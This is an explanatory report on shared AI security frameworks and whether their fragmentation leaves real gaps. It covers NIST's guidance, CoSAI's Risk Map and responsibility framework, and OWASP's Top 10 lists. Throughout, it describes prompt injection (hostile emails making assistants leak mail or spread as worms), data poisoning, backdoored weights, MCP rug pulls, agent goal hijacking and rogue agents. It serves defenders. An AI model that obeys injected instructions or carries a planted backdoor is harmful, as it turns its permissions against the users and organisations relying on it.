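# Industry-led shared security frameworks for AI systems: what they cover and whether fragmentation causes real gaps

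## What a shared AI security framework is and what fragmentation means

A shared AI security framework is security guidance, a list of threats or protective measures, or a tool that several organisations produce together to help others protect AI systems. Companies, non-profits and standards bodies have published many of them. Some cover AI risk in general, and others address one narrow problem, such as checking that nobody has altered a model file. Their users are developers, who train or build AI models and systems, and deployers, who use those systems in their own products or operations. A bank that runs a customer chatbot on a rented model is a deployer, and the company that trained the model is a developer.

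The groups behind these frameworks tend to justify them by saying that AI security guidance is fragmented and that this leaves systems exposed. Whether they are right depends partly on how attackers target AI systems, since some of their methods are new and others are decades old.

### How attackers get at an AI system

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published a detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection at particular length. This attack uses text that the model reads as instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any web page or document the system looks up as one run of text, and nothing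 in that text reliably marks which parts the model should obey.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. In an indirect one, a third party plants it in an email, web page or file that an assistant later reads, so the victim is often the user. Researchers have shown how a hostile email could make a mail assistant forward private messages to the attacker, or could spread as a worm by making the assistant send copies of it to everyone in the address book. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by passing data separately from commands, but language models have no such separation. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues knew of no defence that fully protected against prompt injection, and they suggested that designers assume some attacks will succeed.

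Training data is open to tampering because developers gather much of it from sources they do not control. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the data itself. An attacker can buy domains on the list and replace their content, and the next developer to download the dataset trains on it. A fairly small share of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, which is a word or phrase that makes the model drop its safeguards or give answers the attacker chose. A partial remedy from ordinary security is for the publisher to release a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data does), which the downloader checks. This catches later changes but not poison that was in the data from the start, and finding a few bad examples in a huge corpus may be very difficult.

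Many organisations also download finished models, and a tampered model file can do harm in two ways. First, it can carry ordinary malicious code, which scanning tools can look for. Files in Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, can run commands as soon as somebody loads them, and *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that developers report in AI projects, found frequent use of the format. Second, the file can contain a backdoor in the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. A backdoor in the weights looks like any other set of numbers, and researchers have found backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. Detecting these backdoors takes new methods, and Vassilev and colleagues could cite only proposed ones.

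A model's weights are also worth stealing, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's limits. Most of the protection comes from older security measures: access control, encryption and logging. An attacker who can't reach the weights may still learn something about the model by sending it many queries and studying the replies. Owners can make this harder by limiting the number of queries and the detail in the replies.

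Finally, agents are AI systems that act through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. The software around the model prompts it, reads the output, carries out any tool call the output contains and feeds the result into the next prompt. If that result contains an injected instruction, the attacker can use the agent's permissions. An attacker may now need only to put text where the agent will read it, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the code. The long-standing rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, limits the damage.

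*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) distinguishes old security problems from new ones with two examples. An inference server (the machine that runs a model and answers requests) with no login is an infrastructure failure. A tool description that hides instructions for the model is an attack that works through the meaning of the text, and a conventional scanner has no obvious way to recognise it. A breach through a server with no login is weak evidence that AI guidance is at fault, because people don't need an AI framework to know that a server should have a login.

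### Five kinds of product

People use the word "framework" for things that do quite different jobs:

- A threat taxonomy is an organised list of the ways in which a system can fail or come under attack. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems.
- A control catalogue is a structured list of controls (specific measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack) against which an assessor can check an organisation. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large general one, and NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt it to AI systems.
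- A process framework sets out how an organisation should find and handle risks, and leaves the choice of measures largely to the organisation. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known example in AI.
- A technical specification or tool is something that engineers build into their systems. SLSA, for example, specifies how to record the provenance of software: where it came from and how somebody made it.
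- A certification scheme adds an outside auditor. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of 2023, accredited bodies certify that an organisation manages AI properly.

Work in this field often refers to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after public drafts and workshops with companies and other agencies, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as voluntary. Its four functions are Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities; Map, which covers the setting in which a system operates and the risks that arise there; Measure, which covers testing and tracking those risks; and Manage, which covers deciding which risks to act on and how. The framework covers more than security, listing "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy.

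NIST has since added a playbook, which suggests ways to carry out the framework's four functions, and a profile for generative AI. The profile, released in July 2024, names twelve risk areas and more than two hundred possible actions. NIST is now revising the base document. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page, one task from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

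The AI RMF is voluntary and has no certificate, but it carries slightly more weight than that suggests. Dhiman (2026) reports in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Colorado's original AI law let companies rely on it, or on ISO/IEC 42001, as part of a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The framework describes outcomes rather than particular defences, so an organisation could follow it conscientiously without finding specific instructions on, for example, how to store model files.

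ISO/IEC 42001 has a comparable limit. Its annex contains thirty-eight controls under nine objectives, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The auditor examines the organisation's management system, which includes its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. A certificate is therefore evidence of orderly management, but only indirect evidence that a given chatbot will withstand an attack.

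### What fragmentation can mean

Fragmentation means that several uncoordinated frameworks cover the same field with differing terms, scope or advice. Having many frameworks is not fragmentation by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating four general cybersecurity frameworks as different views of one security programme and not as competitors, though it cautions that none of the four was about AI systems. By the same reasoning, a team can use ATLAS to think about attackers, SP 800-53 to choose controls and the AI RMF to organise the work without having to reconcile them. In practice, complaints about fragmentation cover four more specific problems.

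One form of fragmentation is conflicting terms. Ordinary software security has common reference systems: CVE numbers for individual known flaws, CWE for types of flaw and CVSS for severity. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted equivalent for classifying weaknesses in AI, and calls the existing attempts incomplete or inconsistent. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" differently. Participants at a NIST workshop in January 2026 asked for a consistent taxonomy.

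NIST's own terminology has since become inconsistent. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its attack catalogue, which adds an index of attacks on agents. The draft is meant to help establish a common language for the field, yet it uses "super intelligence (SI)" where the 2025 edition used "AI". Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a system far beyond human ability. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page also uses that name for a document whose published draft is titled "Cyber AI Profile". These differences make guidance harder to find, but it is much less clear that they leave any system open to attack.

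Uneven coverage is a separate complaint and is harder to assess. Chang and colleagues rated MITRE ATLAS, NIST's attack catalogue, the lists from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security) and other industry frameworks on seven points, including supply chains and systems with several agents. Each fell short on at least one. On multi-agent systems and tools, for example, ATLAS got a "no" and the NIST and OWASP documents got a "partial". Only Cisco's own framework got a "yes" on all seven points, as one would expect, since Cisco chose the criteria and did the rating. The individual ratings may well be fair, but someone without a product in the comparison needs to check them.

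*MCP-38* (2026) gives a more concrete example, involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. In a "rug pull", a tool behaves well until the user has approved it and then changes. *MCP-38* finds that this threat falls under several categories of OWASP's list for agents but matches none of them exactly, so an engineer who looks it up gets several partial answers. *MCP-38* also rates the AI RMF's coverage of MCP threats as "none", which is accurate but hardly a fault, because the AI RMF is a process framework and not a list of attacks. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) observes that ATLAS lacks an assessment workflow and that the AI RMF avoids prescribing measures, but these omissions too should count as gaps only if the frameworks were meant to include those things.

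Fragmentation also duplicates work. Dhiman describes organisations in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the engineers use the AI RMF and the lawyers read the EU's AI Act, so each group produces its own inventory of AI systems, risk register and monitoring reports. The usual remedy is a crosswalk, a table or database that links equivalent entries in different frameworks. Dhiman thinks crosswalks are useful but can mislead, because they make a binding law, a voluntary guide and a certifiable standard look interchangeable. The three also differ in what they govern and what they count as risk. The AI Act sorts systems largely by whether their purpose is on a list, whereas the AI RMF asks organisations to measure risk in context. Duplication first raises costs, and becomes a security problem only if the paperwork takes time away from protecting systems.

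The last problem is unclear responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, whose consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. Some of the experts objected that the vulnerability lies in the whole AI system rather than in the model, and that it is already hard to hold vendors of ordinary software responsible for their flaws. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, still lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work.

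### Three kinds of gap

Fragmentation is a property of the guidance. Gaps are what an attacker can use, and they come in kinds that need different remedies.

A coverage gap is a real threat or control that a framework does not mention. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* reports that existing frameworks omit many of the problems developers run into, and suggests this is because their authors relied mainly on academic and white papers. But the problem it found most often was incompatibility between software dependencies at runtime, which at first sight looks more like a reliability fault than a security vulnerability.

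A practice gap is a control that published guidance recommends but an organisation has not put in place. Safer formats than pickle have existed for years, so a project that loads pickle files from strangers today probably has a practice gap. Repeating the advice in another document may not change much.

A responsibility gap arises when a developer and a deployer each assume that a control is the other's job. For example, a company might connect a rented model to its staff's email. The model's developer can train it to give less weight to instructions inside messages, and the company, as deployer, can restrict what the assistant may send and to whom. Even if both have read excellent guidance, the deployer may assume that the training is sufficient while the developer assumes that every deployer will restrict permissions. Neither defence would then be in place against an email containing injected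 instructions.

A new or merged framework can close a coverage gap by adding the missing item. It can help with a responsibility gap if it assigns the task and the parties accept it. It helps with a practice gap only if the organisation failed to act because it did not know what to do, rather than because it lacked money, time or will.

### The argument for shared frameworks, and how to test it

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes AI security as a fragmented endeavour, and OWASP's *MOSAIC*, a project to coordinate the bodies that write such guidance, follows the thought through from overlapping advice to confused teams to exposure. Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

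1. Organisations write AI security guidance without coordinating.
2. The resulting frameworks conflict with one another or leave things out.
3. Practitioners therefore protect their systems worse.
4. Security incidents follow.
5. A shared framework would prevent them.

Any of these could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

Lack of coordination is the easiest form of fragmentation to check. The evidence for it would be frameworks of the same kind, on the same subject, whose authors took no account of each other's work. Shared authors, cross-references and official crosswalks would be evidence against it, and some of these exist. NIST publishes a crosswalk for the AI RMF and says it intended the framework to align with others' efforts.

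Finding conflicts and omissions requires comparing the frameworks entry by entry. *AppSec Core* (2026), for example, maps 31 security sources, ten of them about AI systems or agents, to a single model of secure software engineering. It adds five of the AI sources last to test whether recent AI material would need a new structure. A real conflict would be two pieces of advice that a team cannot follow at the same time. Different names for the same control are a less serious problem. An omission matters much more if all the frameworks share it, because a reader can fill a gap in one framework from another. The comparison also needs an independent list of real attacks and failures, or it will only show what the frameworks lack relative to each other.

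The claim about practitioners is harder to test because it concerns cause and effect. A good test would give some teams a single merged guide and others the usual separate frameworks, then measure how well each team secured the same system. Comparing existing organisations is cheaper but less reliable, since firms that use many frameworks may also be larger, richer or more heavily regulated. Surveys are weaker evidence still. Chang and colleagues cite Cisco research in which only 29 percent of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. That suggests many companies are unprepared, but not that fragmented guidance is the reason. Interviews showing that teams knew which controls they needed but skipped them to save time would count against the claim.

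To show that fragmentation contributes to incidents, investigations would have to establish which control was missing, whether anyone had published it beforehand, whether the victim knew of it, and why it was not in place. A case supports the argument if a team followed one framework and was harmed by something that only another one covered, or if contradictory advice misled the team. A case counts against it if the missing control was basic and every framework recommended it, or if no known control would have stopped the attack, which may be true of some prompt injections.

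The number of organisations that have joined a coalition or downloaded its documents shows only adoption. Testing whether a framework prevents security incidents requires data on breaches, losses or measured security, ideally from before and after adoption and with similar non-adopters for comparison. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful organisations are probably the first to take up a new framework and would have had fewer breaches anyway. If adopters fared no better than comparable non-adopters, that would be evidence against prevention, provided that they had actually put the controls in place. If they had adopted the framework on paper and changed little, the result would instead be evidence of the practice gap.

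## The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) grew out of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of security practices and tools published in 2023 that covers AI systems from training data to finished application. Google believed that putting such a framework into practice required a forum where companies could work together, and it spent about a year assembling one. It launched CoSAI at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, by Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024), lists thirteen other founders: Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz.

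CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a consortium that hosts standards and open-source work. OASIS provides CoSAI's basic rules and some staff. CoSAI's papers are voluntary guidance, not formal OASIS standards. They cover only security, not fairness, hallucinations, deepfakes or harmful content.

More than forty organisations had joined CoSAI by September 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The Premier Sponsors, who pay the most, included EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Of the original companies, only Chainguard was missing from the list of founding sponsors. CoSAI has since announced Meta as a Premier Sponsor.

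### Who decides

The Project Governing Board gives final approval to CoSAI's papers, and each sponsor has one vote on the board regardless of how much it pays in dues. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues ranging from $70,000 for a Premier Sponsor to $1,300 for academic institutions and some other sponsors.

Larger payments matter more on the technical steering committee, which plans the technical work and votes on finished papers before the board does. Under rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted and later updated, every Premier or founding sponsor may appoint one member. The board can add up to one member per workstream (CoSAI's name for a working group) from organisations that are not sponsors. CoSAI has four workstreams, so the board can add at most four of these outsiders, while at least eighteen companies on the September 2025 list qualified for a seat. The committee sends one voting member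 to the board, who must be an outsider so that no company votes twice.

OWASP was the first outside organization to join the committee. Van der Veer (2025) reported in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* that the board had agreed unanimously to invite it. The AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance have since joined. The board's chairs come from Google and Cisco, and the committee's come from IBM and Anthropic, all of which are sponsors.

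The workstreams are much more open. Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can join the meetings and propose changes on GitHub, and workstream leaders do not have to work for a sponsor.

The AI Shared Responsibility Framework, published in May 2026, illustrates how a document gets from draft to approval. It started as a public proposal on GitHub, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, which asked readers whether the idea was too opinionated or too complex. One alternative considered was to adopt the model Microsoft uses for its Azure cloud, but that model lacked industry-specific regulation and predated agents. Another was to work with the Cloud Security Alliance on its 2023 proposal.

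CoSAI's workstreams edit drafts by "lazy consensus", meaning a change goes through unless someone objects. Major changes should stay open for comment for at least seven working days. The drafts are public, and an outside developer built an online tool, *CoSAI Wizards*, on version 0.7 of the framework. Once a workstream agrees on a final text, the committee and the board review it during the same five days. The committee then votes, after which the board has three to five days to object or request its own vote. The board approved version 1.0 on 26 May 2026. Five days is a short time to study a 35-page document, so serious scrutiny probably has to happen earlier, in the workstream.

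At the launch, some outsiders worried about the sponsors' influence. Peter Wood, chief technology officer of Spectrum Search, warned in ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* that the guidelines could favour large technology companies and keep smaller competitors out. CoSAI replies in *Addressing What’s Next in Securing Enterprise AI* that its work is open, since everything is on GitHub and taking part is free.

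That answers only part of the objection. An outsider can read a draft and argue against it, but the sponsors decide whether to approve it and which workstreams exist. Openness would help people notice a clause that pushes work onto customers, but it would be less help in revealing a subject the sponsors preferred not to take up. OASIS is not entirely separate from the sponsors either, since OASIS Open's *Board of Directors* lists people from Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and EY, alongside others from a university and a research laboratory. None of this is evidence that sponsors have distorted a document, but it means each document needs checking.

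### The four workstreams

CoSAI began with three workstreams and later added one on agents. A July 2026 summary by CoSAI (2026) lists most of what they have published and what is coming next:

- The supply-chain workstream has published a paper on risks and controls, followed by guidance on signing models. It is preparing a scale for rating how well an organisation protects its models and data from tampering.
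- The workstream on preparing defenders has published a review of existing frameworks, an incident response framework and the AI Shared Responsibility Framework. Its next paper applies "zero trust" to AI. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network.
- The risk governance workstream maintains the Risk Map, a database of risks and controls. The launch plan also promised a checklist and a scorecard, but the summary lists neither.
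- The workstream on agents has published design principles, a paper on MCP security, a report on groups of cooperating agents and a paper on how agents prove their identity. A second version of the MCP guidance is on the way.

CoSAI also hosts Project CodeGuard, open-source software that builds security practices into the work of AI coding agents.

CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) goes into more engineering detail than most. It recommends that developers keep a manifest of their training data, with the exact version of each source, a hash of the contents and a record of any processing. It also recommends that they sign each saved copy of a model during training and verify the signature before reusing it. The paper suggests recording which system functions a model's software normally calls, so that an unexpected attempt to open a file or reach the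 network raises an alarm. This could catch an injected instruction that makes the system send data out. It would probably not catch a tampered model that produces false credit scores, one of the paper's examples, because a false score need not involve any unusual call.

### The Risk Map

Google donated data from SAIF, including the Risk Map, to CoSAI, which took over the map's development. OASIS announced the donation on 16 September 2025, fourteen months after CoSAI's launch.

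CoSAI gives a lack of common vocabulary as one reason for the map. People have called the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking and jailbreaking, which makes it hard to track. The map consists of structured files that software can read, with tables and diagrams made from them. It has four kinds of entry:

- Components are the parts of an AI system, in four groups: data, infrastructure, model and application. The lower half of the diagram shows how developers create a model, and the upper half shows how they build applications around it.
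- Risks are what can go wrong with those parts, such as data poisoning or model theft. Google's original map had fifteen. CoSAI has since added more, many of them about agents, such as an agent that keeps calling tools in an endless loop.
- Controls are the countermeasures. There are now thirty-five, each linked to the risks it reduces.
- Personas are the roles that own controls or suffer from risks, such as the model provider and the application developer.

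Suppose that a company downloads a model from a public website and somebody has altered its weights. The Risk Map files this under "Model Source Tampering". In notes on the map's links and labels, CoSAI (2025) places the risk in development, training and deployment, and marks it as a threat to integrity, reliability and safety. The attacker needs a position in the supply chain or at a service provider. Six controls address the risk by name:

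| Control | What it involves | Roles that own it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity management | Signing models and data, and setting rules for which repositories to trust | Model provider, data provider, model serving |
| Execution integrity | Checking signatures or hashes when the model runs | Platform provider, model serving |
| Inventory management | Keeping a record of all models, data and code | Model provider, data provider |
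| Access controls | Limiting who can reach stored models and data | Model provider, data provider, model serving |
| Secure-by-default tooling | Using software and hardware with safe settings | Platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer |
| Isolated computing | Separating the model from other users of the machine | Platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer |

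Seven general controls, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) and incident response, apply to every risk.

A company that puts the downloaded model into its product is an application developer in CoSAI's terms, and only the last two controls in the table belong to that role. Neither involves checking the model's signature. If the company also runs the model on its own servers, it takes on the "model serving" role and becomes responsible for that check. CoSAI's Risk Map Explorer shows people the risks and controls for their role, so someone who selects only "application developer" could miss the signature check, which is the most important control here.

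The map also links its risks and controls to other frameworks. It matches Model Source Tampering with the supply-chain entry in OWASP's list for language models, and with "tampering" and "elevation of privilege" in STRIDE, Microsoft's older scheme for classifying threats. It matches the integrity control with two countermeasures in MITRE ATLAS and item MS-2.3 of the NIST AI RMF. CoSAI describes these links as best-effort, and the organizations behind the other frameworks have not endorsed them.

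The NIST link needs correcting. CoSAI's notes expand "MS" as Manage and describe MS-2.3 as integrity verification. In NIST's framework, MS stands for Measure, and Measure 2.3 covers measuring a system's performance in conditions similar to actual use. An engineer who followed the link would find little about tampered models. OWASP's supply-chain entry is a much better match, so some links in the crosswalk are more useful than others.

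CoSAI's own terms are also slightly inconsistent. The map's introduction counts seven personas, but the AI Shared Responsibility Framework refers to the map's eight. One passage in the introduction still divides everyone into "Model Creator" and "Model Consumer", as Google's version did. These are small editing errors, but they show how hard it is to keep shared terms consistent even within one coalition.

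### CoSAI's review of other frameworks

In July 2025 CoSAI's board approved a review of existing guidance from the point of view of the people who defend AI systems. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) covers government, industry and academic work and finds a different weakness in each:

- NIST's AI RMF and its generative AI profile help organisations identify risks, but say too little about what to do next. They also assume ordinary software releases, whereas developers may update models continuously.
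- The Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, leaves out AI.
- MITRE ATLAS describes attacks well but lacks practical defences.
- OWASP's Top 10 for language models is easy to act on, but narrow and hard to fit into a company's wider risk management.
- Amazon's scoping matrix for generative AI helps to settle who is responsible for security, with little technical detail.
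- The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues more than a thousand risks and offers minimal advice on reducing them.

CoSAI concludes that "the most pressing challenge" is turning frameworks into working defences. A company may read in one document that it should "establish AI governance" and find a highly technical defence in another, with no guidance in between for its security team.

This diagnosis differs from the one on CoSAI's website, which starts with inconsistent and isolated guidelines. If the main problem is that guidance is too abstract, merging the documents would not help much, but better instructions would, even if the number of frameworks stayed the same. CoSAI also blames overlap, saying that teams lose time reconciling NIST's terms with those of ATLAS. It gives no figures for the time lost and no case in which the confusion led to a breach.

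Some of CoSAI's criticisms of other frameworks go too far. ATLAS has a list of countermeasures, and CoSAI's own Risk Map links to it. CoSAI also argues that current frameworks miss the mixing of data and instructions that makes prompt injection possible, but in the same review it credits OWASP with advice that organisations can use against prompt injection immediately.

The evidence on the review's independence is mixed. Two Amazon employees contributed to the review, yet it criticises Amazon's matrix. But it mentions Google's framework approvingly without assessing its weaknesses, and one of the reviewers worked for Google. A reader comparing frameworks would want all of them assessed in the same way.

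CoSAI has called for frameworks to converge instead of multiplying, but it has since published several of its own. The Risk Map adds another framework that covers much of the same ground as ATLAS and OWASP's lists, although its links make it easier to move between them. The AI Shared Responsibility Framework more plausibly fills a gap, because most of the earlier documents focus on what to do rather than who should do it.

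### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

Cloud computing companies have long published lists of what they secure and what the customer must secure. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends this idea to AI to address the responsibility gap. It uses five layers: the business that uses a system, the information it handles, the application, the platform it runs on and the model provider. Its main rule is that exactly one party should be accountable for the result of each activity, though others may do the work or support it.

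CoSAI's main example is a customer chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past its safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the duties among four parties, and separately suggests documents that each could produce as evidence:

| Party | Accountable for | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses | Model card (a description of the model and its limits), red-team report |
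| Cloud platform | Keeping customers' systems apart, which limits the damage | Independent security audit |
| Application developer | Safeguards, checks on input and limits on the data the chatbot can reach | Design documents, safety tests |
| Deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access and preparing for incidents | AI policy, risk register |

A bank that builds its own chatbot on a rented model is both the application developer and the deployer, so it is responsible for most of the measures that could have stopped the leak. This seems reasonable, because the bank can disconnect the database, whereas no model developer can yet promise that a model will resist every injection. But it makes the model developer's duty rather light. The clearest thing the developer can do about the weakness is document it. Anthropic, Meta and IBM all contributed to the framework, so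 a customer might reasonably ask for something more definite, such as test results for each new version of a model.

The framework doesn't always follow its own rule. For a company that builds on a managed platform, one table marks responsibility for retrieved documents as "shared". Elsewhere, CoSAI uses "shared" to mean that each side has defined duties, but the table doesn't define them for retrieved documents. These documents can carry indirect prompt injections, and the company and its platform provider could each still assume that the other was checking them.

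For agents, accountability depends on how freely the agent acts. If a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation remains accountable. If the agent carries out plans that people approve or supervise, accountability moves to the application developer. If people step in only for exceptions, or only review the results afterwards, the application developer and the agent platform provider share accountability, which is another exception to the rule of one accountable party per activity.

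CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates contracts with a financial firm's suppliers. The platform company provides the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer limits what the agent may agree to, and the firm sets the business rules and decides when a person must step in. This is useful because the firm settles who is responsible for what before it deploys the agent, rather than in a legal dispute afterwards.

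CoSAI also argues from two real cases, but they are weak evidence for a security problem. In one, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay. CoSAI says nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise, but it cites no evidence about how the airline divided the work. The failure was a wrong answer, not an attack, which puts it outside CoSAI's usual scope, and there was little doubt in the end about who was liable. In the other case, a customer talked a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new car for one dollar. That is closer to an attack, but the dealer was still the obvious party to limit what its chatbot could offer.

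The framework has no means of enforcement. CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to laws and contracts, and suggests that companies write the division of duties into their agreements with suppliers. A large bank may be able to insist on such terms, but a small firm that accepts a supplier's standard terms is less likely to get them and may use the framework mainly as a list of questions to ask before buying.

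### Evidence of use

CoSAI publishes little about who uses its work. Neither its two-year summary nor its GitHub page gives the number of organisations that have adopted the Risk Map or the AI Shared Responsibility Framework. In July 2026, its GitHub page showed the following figures. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy, often made in order to change it.

| Repository | Stars | Forks |
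|---|---|---|
| Agents | 120 | 40 |
| Risk Map and related tools | 92 | 35 |
| Preparing defenders | 63 | 36 |
| Supply chain | 54 | 10 |
| Risk governance | 34 | 5 |

These numbers are modest for a coalition of this size, although a security team can read a paper without leaving a trace on GitHub. Like CoSAI's member count, they are at most a sign of adoption.

The other signs of use come from individuals. *CoSAI Wizards* turns the Shared Responsibility Framework into an interactive guide. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, applied the framework to Anthropic's products about two weeks after its release and said nobody had yet written such a mapping. Both show interest in the framework, but neither shows what happened when a company used it to protect a system.

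As it stands, CoSAI's implementation plan for the framework would produce little evidence about outcomes. One measure of success in the first thirty days is that a company has assigned all its AI systems to the five layers. A company could do that and still leave its chatbot connected to a database the chatbot doesn't need. The plan also includes a more promising step, in which companies review their past AI incidents and ask whether it was clear who was responsible. If several companies published their answers, they would help show how often responsibility gaps lead to harm.

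## The OWASP Top 10 lists and MITRE ATLAS

CoSAI's Risk Map links its entries to OWASP's Top 10 lists and MITRE ATLAS, two better-known threat taxonomies. An OWASP list ranks the weaknesses that leave an application open to harm, whereas ATLAS records what attackers do at each stage of an attack. Many of the gaps critics find in either follow from this difference in purpose, but a few are real omissions.

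### How OWASP makes its lists

OWASP has long published a Top 10 of risks for web applications, and it now uses the same format for AI. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications deals with products built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer chatbots. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. It ranks these ten risks:

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
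| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against the developer's intentions | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data, such as passwords or personal records | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from elsewhere turns out to be unsafe | 3 |
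| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody tampers with the data used for training or fine-tuning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests overload the service or run up huge costs | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but convincing output leads to a bad decision or action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") |
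| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The numerical index used to look up documents leaks data or returns tampered material | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security-testing software, explains how OWASP set this order. Practitioners voted on the risks, as they had for earlier editions. For the first time, OWASP also compared the vote with a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs, another security company, adds that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and that OWASP built software classifiers to sort them.

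The two sources differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less damage than experts expect, and the incident data can't show which explanation is correct.

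Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, so it ended up seventh. The choice of databases may partly explain the gap, because a collection of AI harms will contain many wrong answers that had nothing to do with an attack, like the one from Air Canada's chatbot.

The votes matched the incident record much more closely on excessive agency, which rose the most among the top five. The ranking is still mostly expert opinion, but OWASP can now show where that opinion differs from the record.

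OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and guides from security companies name the entries. Four involve an attacker influencing an agent: hijacking its goal, misusing its tools, abusing its identity and privileges, and poisoning its memory. Two more, supply-chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution, are familiar from ordinary software. The list also includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others. In "human-agent trust exploitation", a confident agent misleads a person into approving something harmful. The tenth entry, rogue agents, covers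 agents that drift outside their intended role, which Fidelis Security notes can happen with or without an attacker.

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with the agentic list. According to OWASP's announcement, the list's review board included Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's attack catalogue, and people from Cisco, Microsoft, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute. This is evidence that the people who write these frameworks do not work in isolation.

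Companies that sell AI security products also take part. In September 2026, OWASP welcomed F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. Palo Alto Networks contributed to the LLM list, and its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches one of the company's products to several of the agentic risks. There is no sign that sponsors biased the vote, but sellers gain when buyers worry about a risk that their product addresses, which is another good reason to compare the vote with incidents.

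OWASP publishes AI security material beyond the Top 10 lists. Its *AI Exchange* is a separate 384-page guide, and OWASP has also taken on an Agent Control Standard, meant to help enforce limits on agents while they run. Even someone who looked only at OWASP's work would have to decide which document to use.

### How MITRE builds ATLAS

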